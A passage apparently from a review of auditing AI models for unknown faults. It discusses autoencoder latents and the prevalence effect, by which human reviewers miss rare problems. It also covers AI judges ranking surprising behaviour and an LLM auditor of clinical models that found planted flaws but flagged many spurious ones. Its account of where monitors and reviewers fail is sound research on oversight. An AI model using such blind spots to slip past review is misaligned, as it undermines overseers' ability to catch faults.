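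The headline study also used a measured outcome, clicks, to narrow thousands of latents down to a few. An overseer looking for unknown faults often has no such outcome. In the earlier comparison of methods for finding differences between two models, a language model that simply read the text sometimes did as well as autoencoders. Autoencoders seem most useful as one more source of ideas, especially when someone can check them directly.

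### Deciding what is odd

Most of these searches end with a person reading a list of results. In laboratory tasks modeled on baggage screening, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A reviewer who has read a thousand ordinary transcripts may be more likely to overlook the one that matters. Trying to explain the transcripts could make this worse. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, quote Bob Rehder, a New York University professor, who wrote that explanation encourages learners to look for general patterns and may cause them to overlook exceptions.

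None of the AI-judge studies described above tests for either weakness. A judge that reads each transcript in a separate session has no memory of the ordinary ones before it, so it may avoid the prevalence effect. It could still favor a general pattern over an exception, as the judge in the git log example did.

Researchers increasingly rely on AI models to decide what is surprising. Murray and colleagues told SURF's judge to prefer surprising responses, Chowdhury and colleagues had a model rank the entries in their catalog by how surprising or dangerous they were, and CHIVE began by having a model rate how unexpected each behavior seemed.

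A test in medicine gives some reason for caution. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) had a language model examine 32 models trained on clinical trial data, using only queries and the predictions they returned. It found planted flaws in 96% of runs, but many of the other problems it reported did not hold up when the researchers checked the model. The relationships it flagged as unexpected held in later patients no more often than those from a regression scan, a standard statistical search that does not assess surprise.
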